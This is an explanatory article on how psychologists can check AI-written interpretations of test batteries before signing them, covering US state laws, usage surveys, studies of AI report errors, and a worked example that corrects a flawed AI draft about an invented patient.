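# Training clinicians to check AI-written interpretations of psychological tests before they enter the record

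## How AI drafts a test interpretation, and who answers for it

In a psychological assessment, a psychologist combines test results with interviews, observation and earlier records to answer a question about a person, such as whether a child has a learning disability or whether a man's memory has declined since his stroke. The psychologist usually gives several tests, together called a test battery, and writes a report that interprets them as a whole. The report goes into the clinical record, the lasting file on a patient that other professionals rely on. Software can now draft that report with a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.

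The psychologist who signs the report is responsible for all of it, including the sentences AI wrote. People disagree about how to prepare clinicians for this. Some would teach them to check AI drafts, and others would first have them learn to interpret tests unaided. A third group would reorganize the work so that it depends less on anyone's vigilance. Most of the relevant experiments tested physicians and medical students, so applying their results to psychological testing takes some care.

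### From referral to signature

In an invented case, a school refers a ten-year-old girl who reads poorly, and her mother suspects attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The psychologist interviews the mother, reads the school file and chooses an intelligence test, a reading test, and an attention questionnaire that the mother and the teacher each fill in. He watches the girl work and takes notes. The answer forms, scores, interview notes, observations and earlier records are the source data, and his report may rest only on them.

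Then he scores the tests. A raw score is a simple count, say 31 words read correctly, and it means little until one knows how other ten-year-olds do. Test publishers therefore try each test on a large comparison group and print tables that convert raw scores to a common scale. Two scales matter most. A standard score has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in the comparison group (the standard deviation measures spread: about two thirds of people fall within one of it from the mean). A T score, common in personality tests and symptom questionnaires, has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If z is the number of standard deviations by which someone stands above or below the mean, the standard score is 100 + 15z and the T score is 50 + 10z. A percentile gives the percentage of the comparison group that scored lower. Where scores follow the usual bell curve, the three line up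 like this:

| Distance from the mean | Standard score | T score | Percentile (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below | 70 | 30 | 2 |
| 1 below | 85 | 40 | 16 |
| At the mean | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 above | 115 | 60 | 84 |
| 2 above | 130 | 70 | 98 |

Most scores fall near the average, so a ten-point gain changes a child's percentile more there than at the extremes. A child whose standard score rises from 100 to 110 passes about a quarter of her age group, while one who goes from 130 to 140 passes about two in a hundred. The same number can also be low on one test and high on another. A standard score of 70 on a memory test is very low, but a T score of 70 on an anxiety questionnaire is very high and means a lot of anxiety.

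The psychologist checks the validity indicators before he interprets anything. These are tests or scales that show whether effort and answers were credible enough for the other scores to count. If they show no problem, he considers each score separately. Reading is 78, around the 7th percentile. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is 82, around the 12th. The T score for inattention is 72 based on the mother's answers, which is higher than for almost all children of that age, and 56 based on the teacher's, which is ordinary.

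Combining the results is harder. The mother mentioned that the girl has slept badly since her parents separated in spring. The psychologist noted that the girl had left her glasses at home on the day of the reading test. A reading disorder could explain the 78, but so could the missing glasses. ADHD could explain the 72, but the diagnosis requires symptoms in more than one setting, and the teacher's form does not show them. A careful psychologist would probably repeat the reading test and ask more about sleep before writing a conclusion that will follow the girl through school.

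### Where the language model comes in

In November 2025 PAR, an American test publisher, launched AI Report Writer for school psychologists and for private clinicians who assess school-age children. PAR says the software pulls scores and key details from files the clinician uploads and produces a draft for the clinician to edit. The product page, *AI Report Writer*, lists dozens of compatible tests from PAR and its competitors, including the main Wechsler intelligence test for children. The available sections include the reason for referral, parent and teacher interviews, cognitive testing, a comprehensive summary, eligibility for special education under federal law, and recommendations. Together they cover nearly everything in the girl's case after the testing itself. The user also chooses a level of detail and a tone, such as "parent-friendly" or "positive-focused", so the same scores can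 produce rather different texts.

PAR writes that it trained its model "exclusively on valid psychological assessment instruments". This presumably refers to a later stage of training, because a model that writes fluent English must have learned from far more text than test materials. PAR also reports that it rigorously evaluated the tool for accuracy, but it gives no error rate on the product page. PAR says final responsibility "always rests with the professional using the tool."

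PAR has not explained there how its tool works, but tools of this kind share a general design. Software extracts numbers and text from the uploaded files and places them in the model's input, along with instructions about section and tone. The model then generates the draft piece by piece, selecting continuations that its training makes probable given the preceding text. Scores in the input make some sentences much more probable than others, so the draft can be correct, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that a sentence follows from the scores. Poor reading, weak working memory and inattention at home often appear together in texts about ADHD, so the girl's AI draft might well contain a sentence such as "Ratings indicate marked inattention at home and at school." The source data support the claim about home but contradict the one about school, and the wording gives no sign of the error.

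A vendor can add safeguards, such as comparing every number in the draft with the number in the file. This check would catch a miscopied score but not a mistaken explanation of why the girl reads slowly.

Computers have written interpretations of personality questionnaires since the 1960s, long before language models. The early programs stored statements written by experts, each with a rule for when it applied, and printed the ones that fitted the scores. Psychologists learned to treat the printout as one input to their own judgement. A 2006 review, *Computer utilization and clinical judgment in psychological assessment reports*, concluded that computer interpretations and clinical judgement each have weaknesses. It advised clinicians to use only computer interpretations whose validity was supported, and to adopt strategies to reduce errors in their own reasoning.

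That advice suited the older programs better than it suits the new ones. Under fixed rules, the same scores always produced the same paragraph, usually about a single test, and an expert could read the whole library or study how well each paragraph fitted the patients who received it. A language model composes new text each time, may word it differently on a second run, and can draw on several tests, an interview and a school history. The main novelty is in the sentences that connect these findings, such as "Her weak working memory accounts for her slow reading." This is a causal claim that no score contains and no expert approved in advance for children with this profile. A trial of the product can show how often such sentences are right, but only a person with the girl's file can determine whether this one is right about her.

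### How many psychologists use these tools

In a 2024 survey by the American Psychological Association (APA), 29% of psychologists had used generative AI in their practice in the past year. The share was significantly higher in the APA's 2025 survey, according to Michigan Public (2025), and nearly a third of respondents used AI tools monthly, more than double the share a year earlier. Vaile Wright, who directs the APA's work on health care innovation, told the broadcaster that psychologists mostly use AI to help with emails, homework assignments and documentation, and "maybe with some report writing".

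The most detailed American figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025), a report by the National Register of Health Service Psychologists, which credentials psychologists. The Register surveyed 528 people in October 2025, most of them licensed psychologists and members. In the preceding six months, 56.9% had used AI for work. Of these users, 31.6% had it write session or progress notes and 21.1% had it generate recommendations. The published list of main uses does not include test reports. Among all respondents, 30.2% agreed that using AI to write reports is ethical and 29.2% said the same of using it to interpret data, while just over half disagreed in each case. Nearly all users said they review or edit AI text before official use, but this is self-reported. The respondents were 55 years old on average, and younger psychologists may well use AI more, as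 early-career respondents did in the APA's 2024 survey.

In Sweden, Vernmark and Andersson (2026) surveyed 1,077 licensed psychologists, interns and students in January and February 2026 for *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master’s Students*. Of those who answered the question, 30.5% used generative AI professionally every day or every week, and more than a third had never used it in their work. The most common professional uses were information retrieval and fact-checking. Because the sample includes students and interns, the Swedish figure is not directly comparable with the American ones. In neuropsychology, the branch that relies most on test batteries, DeRight and Puente (2026) call the uptake of AI "limited and uneven" in *Artificial intelligence in neuropsychological practice*.

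None of these figures measures how many psychologists use AI to draft test interpretations. Presumably far fewer do so than use AI at all.

### The duty to review

The APA's ethics code, which predates language models, already settles who is responsible. The section on scoring and interpretation services in *Standard 9* (2014) holds psychologists responsible for how they apply, interpret and use tests "whether they score and interpret such tests themselves or use automated or other services." It also requires them to choose such services based on evidence that the program is valid. This requirement is easier to meet with a fixed library of statements than with a model that writes new text each time, and a psychologist who buys a report-writing program based on the vendor's assurances has arguably not met it.

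Standard 9.06, *Interpreting Assessment Results*, also explicitly covers "automated interpretations". It requires psychologists to take into account the purpose of the assessment and the situational, personal, linguistic and cultural circumstances that could make an interpretation less accurate. The girl's missing glasses are one such circumstance. If the AI draft omits them and the psychologist signs it anyway, he has failed in a duty that predates the software. Standard 2.05, on delegated work, similarly requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to see that the people they delegate to perform their tasks competently. But it concerns people such as employees, supervisees and interpreters, so the provisions on automated services fit AI drafts better.

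In June 2025 the APA added a document specifically about AI, *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology* (Currier, 2025, in *Ethics, Info, Tech*). Under this guidance, psychologists should evaluate AI output critically, guard against inaccurate content and keep human oversight of clinical work, and ultimate responsibility remains with them. Unlike APA's ethics code, the guidance is not enforceable. APA is also preparing a new code, and the public comment period, which ended in March 2025, drew thousands of comments, according to the International Association of Applied Psychology (IAAP). In August 2026, APA's convention programme still described the new code as a draft (APA, *Ethics Committee Presents*).

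At least three American states have laws in force that require clinicians to review what AI writes, though none of the three laws mentions test interpretation.

Illinois has the broadest rule on responsibility. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows licensed professionals, including clinical psychologists, to use AI to prepare and maintain client records as long as they keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". They may not let AI generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without reviewing and approving them. The act took effect on 1 August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Legislators wrote it with therapy in mind, but it defines therapy services to include services that diagnose, so an assessment that ends in a diagnosis seems to be covered. The act also bars professionals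 from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states", which could cause trouble for report software because the act does not specify whether a drafted paragraph about a depression questionnaire would count.

Nevada comes closest to an explicit duty to check. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 2025, psychologists and other mental health providers must "independently review the accuracy" of any report or information that AI generates or face professional discipline. The duty applies only to billing and to files or notes about individual sessions, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini reads it the same way in *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). The statute also bars providers from using AI in connection with care they give directly to a patient. It defines care to include services relating to diagnosis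 but exempts administrative support, such as "managing records". Nevada may therefore forbid drafting a test interpretation with AI altogether if that counts as care. If it counts as managing records, it is permitted, but the explicit review duty does not apply. A separate provision bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health functions of school psychologists, who are the main market for PAR's product, again with an exception for administrative tasks.

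In Texas, the Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* lets a health care practitioner use AI for diagnostic purposes only if the practitioner reviews all records created with it and tells the patient about its use. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, and *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, a notice to doctors from the liability insurer TMLT, confirms that it is in force. The law does not name psychologists, but its definition of a practitioner covers anyone licensed to provide health care services in the state, which on a natural reading includes them. The standard of review is less clear. An earlier version of the bill, according to a Texas Legislature analysis, called for review to ensure that the data were accurate. The enacted text refers instead to medical records standards developed by the Texas Medical Board, which regulates physicians.

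A psychologist in any of these states therefore knows he must review the draft, but learns almost nothing from the statute about how to do so. He could read the draft through, find it sensible and sign it, and he would probably believe he had done his duty.

### Relying too much on a draft

Over-trust means relying on an AI draft more than its accuracy warrants. If the software almost always copies dates of birth and school names correctly, a quick glance at the background section may be reasonable. But a quick glance at the summary of the girl's results is over-trust if the software's summaries often contain a claim that the scores do not support.

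Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Suppose the psychologist has checked the teacher's questionnaire and correctly judged the T score of 56 unremarkable. He then reads in the draft that inattention is marked at school, decides he must have missed something, and leaves the sentence in.

Complacency is checking an automated aid too little to catch its failures. For example, after thirty drafts without a visible mistake, the psychologist stops opening the score file. He doesn't set aside his own judgement, because he never looks at the evidence he would need to form one. This difference matters for teaching because a rule that clinicians must open the score file before they sign would help with complacency, but it wouldn't have helped the psychologist who distrusted his own reading of the teacher's form, since he had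 already opened the file.

Either habit can lead to two kinds of error in the record. A commission error is accepting something wrong that the aid produced. For example, the phrase "at home and at school" stays in, and the next clinician reads that the girl's symptoms appear in both settings. An omission error is missing something because the aid left it out. The AI draft correctly reports the reading score of 78 as low but contains nothing about the glasses, so the psychologist forgets them too and signs a report that suggests a reading disorder. He would not catch the omission by checking every number in the draft against the score file, because the numbers are all correct. He would have to go back to his own notes from the day of the test.

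## Checking a draft against the test data, step by step

To check an AI draft well, a psychologist needs to know what mistakes to look for, but few researchers have counted them. In the most direct comparison of AI-written and human psychological reports, psychologists rated the quality of the reports, but a report can be rated highly and still contradict the scores it describes.

### Ratings and error counts

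In *Human vs. Machine*, Lockwood, Farmer and colleagues (2025) had 249 licensed American psychologists rate reports on invented cases of ADHD, intellectual disability, depression and anxiety. Humans wrote some of the reports, and GPT-4, in the version available in November 2023, wrote the others. In *Are AI Psychological and Psychiatric Reports Accurate?*, NovoPsych, a company that sells AI report software, says that each psychologist read one report of each kind without knowing which was which. It adds that all the cases involved children, that the humans and GPT-4 had the same data and instructions, and that nobody edited GPT-4's text.

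The psychologists preferred the human reports for writing style, organization and overall quality, but the differences were small, and p values between 0.026 and 0.042 are weak evidence when a study tests six qualities at once. They clearly preferred the model's recommendations (p < 0.001). According to NovoPsych, 73% rated these average or better, compared with 55% for the human ones. The human reports did better on the summaries, which have to bring the findings together, with 65% compared with 52% for the AI reports. Only 43% of the psychologists were comfortable signing the AI report, but only about half were comfortable signing the human one.

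None of the six ratings measures how many statements contradict the data. The sentences "Her processing speed is at the 18th percentile, which is low average" and "Her processing speed is at the 8th percentile, which is impaired" are equally readable and well organized, and a reader who likes one will probably like the other. The reader has to check the score sheet to learn which is true. A rating of the summary comes closer to measuring accuracy, since a good clinician may notice an odd conclusion, but a false conclusion that fits the expected diagnosis will not look odd.

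Research on other reports also suggests that quality ratings and accuracy can differ. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, medical professionals rated 21 ChatGPT reports on spine scans lower than radiologists' reports on every quality they assessed, but the evaluation found no clinically false statements in the AI reports. In the small study *Simplification Of Adult Intelligence Assessment Reports With ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's simplified versions of psychologists' reports on adult intelligence tests were easier to read but scored lower on a quality checklist that psychologists had helped design.

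In *GPT-4 generated psychological reports in psychodynamic perspective* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), ten adults with recurring trouble in their relationships answered 20 questions in writing. GPT-4 used the answers to write a report on each person's inner conflicts, defences and strengths and on the influence of their parents. Seven professors of psychiatry, who could see the answers, most often judged the reports similar to what they would have inferred themselves. The researchers then told the professors that a model had written the reports and asked how many distinct errors or clearly false statements each one contained. The median answer was 0.3 per report and the mean was 1.3.

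The spread matters more than either average. After reading the same ten reports, one psychiatrist put the figure at one error in all ten and another at five errors in every report. GPT-4 had suggested, for example, that a client had grown patient and learned to regulate her emotions by coping with a controlling mother. Nothing the client wrote could show that to be false, so one reader may count it as an error and another as an interesting idea. A report on a test battery contains many more sentences that are clearly right or wrong, but its concluding paragraphs are often just as hard to verify, and two supervisors who mark the same AI draft may well disagree about them.

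The most careful count comes from Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*. They gave transcripts of interviews with young people, most of them at high risk of psychosis, to 11 freely downloadable models. For each of the 15 kinds of symptom the interview covers, such as suspiciousness or hearing voices, a model had to score severity and frequency from 0 to 6 and justify the scores in a summary of a few sentences. Two authors, both experts in such interviews, then compared a tenth of the best model's summaries, roughly 470, with the transcripts.

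The researchers judged 93.3% of the summaries fully accurate, 5.6% slightly inaccurate and 1.0% moderately inaccurate. In 2.7%, the model confabulated, meaning it stated something that was not in the transcript, in a way that affected the score. Most of these confabulations were claims that a symptom distressed the person or interfered with daily life, when the person had reported neither. The wording came from the scoring guidance in the model's instructions. When the researchers supplied example cases to help the models score, some summaries also described symptoms from the examples. Any report software that puts a template or a sample report into the model's input presumably runs the same risk.

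The 2.7% rate applies to a single short summary, and each assessment in the study produced about 8.4 summaries on average. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one such confabulation in an assessment would be 1 − 0.973^8.4, or about 20%. The true figure could be lower, because errors may cluster in a few difficult interviews, or higher, because Zhu and colleagues counted only the confabulations that changed a score.

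The models also tended to overstate symptoms. They scored mild symptoms too high, and in 8 of the 15 cases with the largest disagreements, they had treated something unusual but normal as a symptom, such as mistrust in a person whom others had treated badly. Some summaries made symptoms look more serious by leaving out drug use around the time a symptom began, or a remark that made an experience sound ordinary. Someone who checks a draft should therefore be especially suspicious of sentences that make a person look more disturbed than the notes do.

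### When the model works from scores

NovoPsych argues that a model has much less room to invent when it receives verified test scores instead of a transcript. This is partly right, since a score of 86 in the input leaves less guesswork about severity than a conversation alone. But the numbers can still be wrong, and the model can draw an unsupported conclusion from a correct one.

In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, researchers had ChatGPT score the Hamilton scale, a standard depression rating scale, for people acting as scripted patients. Across the group, its total scores agreed closely with the script (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it repeatedly gave a 3 on four items where the highest possible score is 2, and it sometimes added up the total incorrectly. Its totals were up to 6 points away from the script, while the human experts' totals stayed within 2. A clinician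 who had read only the 0.97 figure would have little reason to expect impossible scores, but could find them within a minute by comparing the items with the form.

Kleiman (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*, tested five models from 2024 on a task used to detect dementia. Twenty-five people had described a drawing of a kitchen scene, and the models had to mark which of 22 details each person mentioned. Three human raters differed from the agreed correct marks on 1.2 details per person on average, and the best models did about as well. Repeated runs of one model agreed far more closely than the three humans did. This consistency is useful for scoring, but it also means that a model that makes a mistake once will probably make it again, so generating a second draft is a poor way to check the first. Kleiman, Rader and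 colleagues (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, found weaker results when GPT-4o scored how well 28 older people retold a story. Its scores correlated at about 0.65 with those of human raters.

These three studies concern scoring. Interpretation has been studied less, and only on a small scale. *ChatGPT as neuropsychologists are we there yet*, a conference abstract, compared ChatGPT with two neuropsychologists on the test results of a handful of candidates for epilepsy surgery. The tests are used with these patients to help identify which part of the brain works poorly. In some cases the first neuropsychologist had concluded that the scores did not point to any side or region. ChatGPT named specific regions anyway, and the second neuropsychologist agreed only in part. The researchers see potential in the method. For a checker, the main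 lesson is that a draft can be more precise than the data allow, which is hard to notice because precise writing sounds expert.

Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and current models probably make fewer simple mistakes. None of the studies gives an error rate for a current model interpreting a full battery, so a psychologist who buys report software today cannot look up how many errors to expect per report.

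### Matching each kind of error to a check

Sorting errors by the check that finds them is useful because a clinician can do one check thoroughly and never do another. The examples in the table come from the case of Elena, a 28-year-old woman whose file and AI draft follow.

| Error | Example | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | A standard score of 86 at the 8th percentile | Compare every figure with the score sheet and redo the conversions |
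| Wrong label | A T score of 62 described as elevated when the cut-off is 65 | Look up the category or cut-off in the test manual |
| Ignored measurement error | A score of 86 treated as exact | Work out the range in which the true score probably lies |
| Ignored validity indicator | A depression score interpreted although the answers were inconsistent | Read the validity indicators before any other score |
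| Invented history | A childhood diagnosis that appears nowhere in the file | Find each biographical statement in the notes or records |
| Unsupported synthesis | "This accounts for her reduced productivity at work" | Ask what else could explain the facts and which finding rules it out |
| Omission | No mention of the failed validity scale | Compare the draft with a list made from the source data beforehand |

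None of these studies tested an order of checks, so the order here rests on practical reasons. The psychologist has to write the list for catching omissions before opening the draft, because it is harder to think of what is missing after reading a fluent summary. Validity comes next, because one failed indicator can rule out a whole paragraph, and the numbers in it then don't need checking. Numbers come before labels, and labels before measurement error, because each check depends on the one before it. The history can be checked at any time before the synthesis. The synthesis must come last, because a conclusion cannot be better than the findings it combines, and reading it early may influence how the psychologist interprets those findings. The psychologist then returns to the list to look for anything the draft left out.

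### Elena's file

Elena comes from a published teaching case about a woman whose productivity at work has become a concern. In the original, a psychologist under time pressure receives a long AI-written report that includes a claim of "impaired cognitive functioning". The psychologist changes a few sections and keeps most of the wording. This version adds scores, notes and a draft, and all the numbers are invented.

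The psychologist gave her an intelligence test and a personality questionnaire. For simplicity, suppose all four intelligence test scores are equally reliable.

| Ability | Standard score | Percentile (about) | Usual label | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 118 | 88 | High average | 109 to 127 |
| Perceptual | 112 | 79 | High average | 103 to 121 |
| Working memory | 88 | 21 | Low average | 79 to 97 |
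| Processing speed | 86 | 18 | Low average | 77 to 95 |

She passed a separate effort test given with the intelligence test. Her T score for depression on the questionnaire was 62, below the manual's cut-off of 65 for an elevated score. She scored 81 on the questionnaire's scale for inconsistent answers, well above the manual's limit of 73. When the psychologist asked about earlier diagnoses in the interview, she said she had none. She also told him that her trouble at work began in March, when a colleague left and she took over his accounts.

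The AI draft includes this paragraph:

> Elena's processing speed (standard score 86, 8th percentile) is in the impaired range, and her depression score is elevated (T score 62). The 32-point difference between her verbal and processing speed scores reflects impaired cognitive functioning. This is consistent with her childhood diagnosis of ADHD and accounts for her reduced productivity at work.

It reads well, and three of its numbers (86, 62 and 32) are correct.

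### Working through the draft

Before he reads the draft, the psychologist goes through the file and writes down what the report must contain: the four ability scores, the passed effort test, the failed inconsistency scale, the absence of earlier diagnoses and the change at work in March. This takes him a few minutes because he tested Elena himself, but someone who had never met her would need longer.

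**Validity.** The Personality Assessment Inventory, a 344-item questionnaire, has four validity scales: inconsistency, infrequency, negative impression and positive impression (*Psychometric properties of the Portuguese version of the Personality Assessment Inventory*). The inconsistency scale compares answers to items with similar content. The infrequency scale counts answers that almost nobody gives, which suggests careless or random responding. The two impression scales pick up people who present themselves as much worse or much better off than is plausible.

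Elena's high inconsistency score means that she often answered similar items differently. She may have been tired, rushed or confused by the wording, and the scale can't distinguish between these causes. Whatever the reason, her depression score has no clear meaning, so the psychologist removes the sentence about depression. If he had checked the cut-off first, he would have seen that 62 is below 65, changed "elevated" to "not elevated" and thought the problem was fixed. But the new sentence would have been equally unsupported, and a later clinician might have read it as evidence that Elena was not depressed. He keeps the ability scores because they come from a different test, and Elena passed that test's effort check.

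**Numbers and labels.** A score of 86 is 14 points below the mean, which is 0.93 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 15. On the bell curve, about 17.5% of people score lower, so Elena is at about the 18th percentile. A psychologist can look this up in the manual's table or type NORM.DIST(86,100,15,TRUE) into a spreadsheet and get 0.175. The 8th percentile corresponds to a score of about 79. Perhaps the draft is missing a digit, but the correction is the same whatever the cause.

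After correcting the percentile, he still has to check the word "impaired." Publishers of intelligence tests commonly label scores from 80 to 89 "low average," and nearly one healthy adult in five scores as low as Elena did. "Impaired" also implies that she has lost an ability or cannot meet ordinary demands. Her percentile only ranks her among people her age, so he would need evidence from her earlier life or daily functioning to support that claim.

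**Measurement error.** If Elena took an equivalent test next week, she would probably not score exactly 86. Publishers express how stable a score is as its reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not chance. Suppose the reliability is 0.90. The standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a person's score and the true score behind it, is then

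15 × √(1 − 0.90) = 15 × √0.10 = 4.7 points.

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 9.3 points, so the range around 86 is about 77 to 95. Those scores run from the 6th to the 37th percentile, which means her true speed could be quite ordinary or distinctly low. The phrase "8th percentile, impaired range" suggests more certainty than the test can support.

Some scoring programs print a slightly different range, which a checker might mistake for an error. These programs shift the centre of the range towards the mean, on the assumption that an extreme score is partly due to good or bad luck. For Elena, the centre becomes 100 + 0.90 × (86 − 100) = 87.4, and the range becomes 79 to 96. Either method is defensible, as long as the report uses the same one throughout.

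Elena scored 118 on verbal reasoning and 86 on fast clerical work, a gap of 32 points. Both scores contain measurement error, so the error of the difference is larger than that of either score: √(4.7² + 4.7²) = 6.7 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 13, so a difference of at least 13 points is probably real and not an accident of that day's testing. Elena is therefore almost certainly better at verbal reasoning than at fast clerical work.

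The draft draws the wrong conclusion from this fact, because a real gap can still be common. How common it is depends on how strongly the two abilities correlate in the population, and test manuals include tables for looking this up. As a rough substitute for such a table, suppose the two scores correlate at 0.4. The differences between them then have a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 − 2 × 0.4) = 16.4 points, and about 43% of a healthy population would have a "reliable difference" of 13 points or more in one direction or the other.

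A gap of 32 points is much less common for this pair, at about 5%. But the draft compares her highest and lowest scores, a pair chosen after the results were in from the six that four scores allow. If all four scores correlate at 0.4, about one person in five has a gap of 32 points or more between the highest and the lowest. Also, 18 of Elena's 32 points come from her verbal score being above average, which is no sign of disorder. The gap may still be worth mentioning because it could explain why she finds some tasks much harder than others, but it doesn't support the phrase "impaired cognitive functioning".

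**Low scores in large batteries.** The same problem gets worse as batteries grow. By definition, 5% of healthy people score below the 5th percentile on any one test. If a battery yields 20 independent scores, the probability that a healthy person has no score that low is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. About 64% of healthy people who take this battery will therefore have at least one low score, which looks alarming if someone reads it in isolation.

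People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, so real test scores are correlated and low scores cluster in fewer people. If all 20 scores correlate at 0.3 with each other, the chance of at least one low score falls to about 45%, and at 0.5 to about 34%. The average stays at one low score per person (20 × 0.05 = 1), so with a correlation of 0.5, about two thirds of healthy people have no low scores and the rest have about three each. When a draft presents several low scores as independent confirmations of the same problem, a checker should remember that two or three together can be less remarkable than they look.

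None of Elena's scores is near the 5th percentile, which is a standard score of about 75. Her 86, at the 18th percentile, is unremarkable even in a short battery. With four independent scores, the chance that at least one is at or below the 18th percentile is 1 − 0.82^4, or 55%. The chance is somewhat lower if the scores are correlated.

**History.** The psychologist searches the file for the childhood diagnosis of ADHD and finds that he had asked Elena about one and she had said no. If the notes had not covered this, he would often have needed to ask her, since a diagnosis missing from the notes may still exist. He has to delete the sentence. It is probably the most dangerous one in the draft, because a future clinician could repeat "diagnosed with ADHD in childhood" from the record without any reason to doubt it. An ADHD diagnosis requires symptoms that began in childhood, so the invented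 history would also supply the evidence that an adult diagnosis most often lacks.

A clinician cannot tell from the output how the phrase got there. The model may have added what usually accompanies such a profile, as with the ten-year-old's supposed inattention at school. Or the phrase may have come from a sample report in the software's instructions, much as the claims of distress in the psychosis summaries came from the scoring guidance.

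**Synthesis.** The last claim to check is that Elena's cognitive profile accounts for her reduced productivity. The earlier checks have ruled out most of the evidence for it. Even if the draft had attributed the problem only to slow processing, and every number were correct, the claim would still need an argument. Her difficulties began in March. Unless something happened to her that month, her processing speed was presumably much the same in February, when she coped. The extra accounts explain the timing better. Slow processing may have made the heavier load harder to manage, and depression could have contributed too, but the only measure of depression in the file is unusable. The psychologist can write that the cause has not been established, or gather more information, for instance by repeating the questionnaire on a quieter day and asking what exactly Elena fails to finish at work.

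**Omissions.** He checks the draft against the list he made at the start. The draft leaves out the failed inconsistency scale, the change at work and her two high average scores, so he adds all three.

### The corrected paragraph

> Elena's verbal (118, 88th percentile) and perceptual (112, 79th) scores were high average, and her working memory (88, 21st) and processing speed (86, 18th) scores were low average. Allowing for measurement error, her true processing speed score is probably between 77 and 95. The gap between her verbal and processing speed scores is larger than measurement error would explain, but such gaps also occur in people without a disorder, and none of her scores indicates impairment. Her answers to the personality questionnaire were too inconsistent to interpret, so I draw no conclusion from its depression score. Elena reported no earlier diagnosis and said that her difficulties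 at work began in March, when she took over a colleague's accounts. These results do not establish why her productivity fell.

The psychologist keeps a note of where each sentence comes from:

| Sentence begins | Support |
|---|---|
| "Elena's verbal" | Score sheet; percentile table and labels in the manual; passed effort test |
| "Allowing for" | Reliability in the manual; standard error of 4.7 |
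| "The gap between" | Score sheet; 13-point threshold; table of how common such gaps are |
| "Her answers" | Inconsistency score of 81 against the manual's limit of 73 |
| "Elena reported" | Interview notes |
| "These results" | No finding in the file separates workload, slow processing and depression as causes |

The last sentence is the only one that no single document supports. To verify it, another clinician would have to read the whole file and look for a finding that the psychologist missed.

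## The case for teaching clinicians to check AI output

The psychologist who corrected Elena's report converted a score to a percentile, looked up a cut-off, searched his interview notes for a diagnosis and asked what had changed in March. A teacher can demonstrate each of these steps, set exercises on it and see whether a student gets it right. This is the main reason some people want to train clinicians to check AI drafts.

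They also argue that a clinician who can't check a draft is signing something he can't vouch for. Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), a work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, write that psychologists already use AI to draft progress notes and generate case conceptualizations (accounts of what causes a person's problems and keeps them going). Every tool makes some errors, and checking is necessary even when they are rare. If one report in fifty contains a serious error, a psychologist who signs 100 a year can expect about two with serious errors, and he has to check all 100 to find them.

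The New Zealand Psychologists Board, which regulates the profession, also argues from psychologists' training in its *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2025). Psychologists learn early to use only tests that are technically and ethically sound, and the Board wants them to examine AI tools just as critically. This comparison works well for choosing a tool but less well for checking its output, because a language model, unlike a scoring table, can be right about one patient and wrong about the next.

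Medical teachers make a similar case. In the Harvard Macy Institute's *How Evidence-Based Medicine Can Provide Solutions for AI's Most Common Errors*, Daniel Novak of the University of California, Riverside, describes his course for medical trainees. Medical students already learn to track down sources and judge the strength of evidence, and he has them apply those skills to AI text. He worries about students who finish training "fluent in prompting but unpracticed in skepticism".

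### What professional bodies ask for

Professional bodies agree that psychologists must review AI output, but they give little help with how to do it.

The New Zealand Psychologists Board tells psychologists always to review AI output, because it may be biased or wrong, and warns that unnoticed omissions can do harm. Psychologists should know enough about a tool's purpose, accuracy, privacy protections, use of data and possible bias to judge whether it suits the case, but they needn't be experts in the technology. The Board encourages those new to AI to seek training or supervision. These are recommendations, though a disciplinary body may use them when it evaluates a psychologist's competence. The Board gives no method for reviewing a draft. It explains that AI changes so quickly that prescriptive guidelines would soon be out of date. That is a good reason not to give instructions for particular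 products, but advice to compare every percentile with the score sheet would stay useful as the products change.

The Australian Psychological Society's guidelines, *Using AI in psychological practice*, are available only to members. According to the public summary, psychologists must verify the accuracy of AI output, and review, edit and clearly identify the text AI wrote. They must also use AI only within their own areas of competence and keep up with how their tools work. The summary doesn't include a procedure for checking. Gemma Sharp, the lead expert on the guidelines, warns that tired clinicians may simply copy and paste, although they remain responsible for whether the text reflects "what actually happened". That standard suits therapy notes, since the therapist was at the session. It is less helpful for a test battery, because a clinician can't tell from remembering the session whether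 a score of 86 is at the 8th or the 18th percentile.

*Top 10 Principles for Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Psychology*, written by Clinton, Elgier and colleagues for the Global Psychology Alliance, calls for AI literacy and critical thinking at every level of psychologists' education and warns of automation bias. The principles were developed from existing codes and 20 survey responses, so they reflect what psychologists in several countries think is right, but the paper does not test whether they work. Its advice on oversight includes monitoring AI output "for plausibility", a check that could miss errors like Elena's childhood diagnosis of ADHD, which was plausible but false.

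In the United States, the discussion has been about whether technology should be a separate competency. The APA's Commission on Accreditation requires nine competencies in the training of health service psychologists (*Training Directors’ Perspectives on Models for Assessing Trainees Competency in Telepsychology*). The title of a 2023 article in a training journal, *Technology is a core competency in professional psychology*, argues for giving technology the same standing. In *Technology-enhanced practice competencies*, Perle, Chandran and colleagues (2025) searched the literature of all the health professions for skills that clinicians need when they use technology with patients. Only 109 papers both named and described a competency. Of these, 77% covered ethics, 69% law and 65% data security. But the review is mostly evidence about remote consultations, because 84% of the papers dealt with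 video and the search ended in March 2023, only months after ChatGPT came out.

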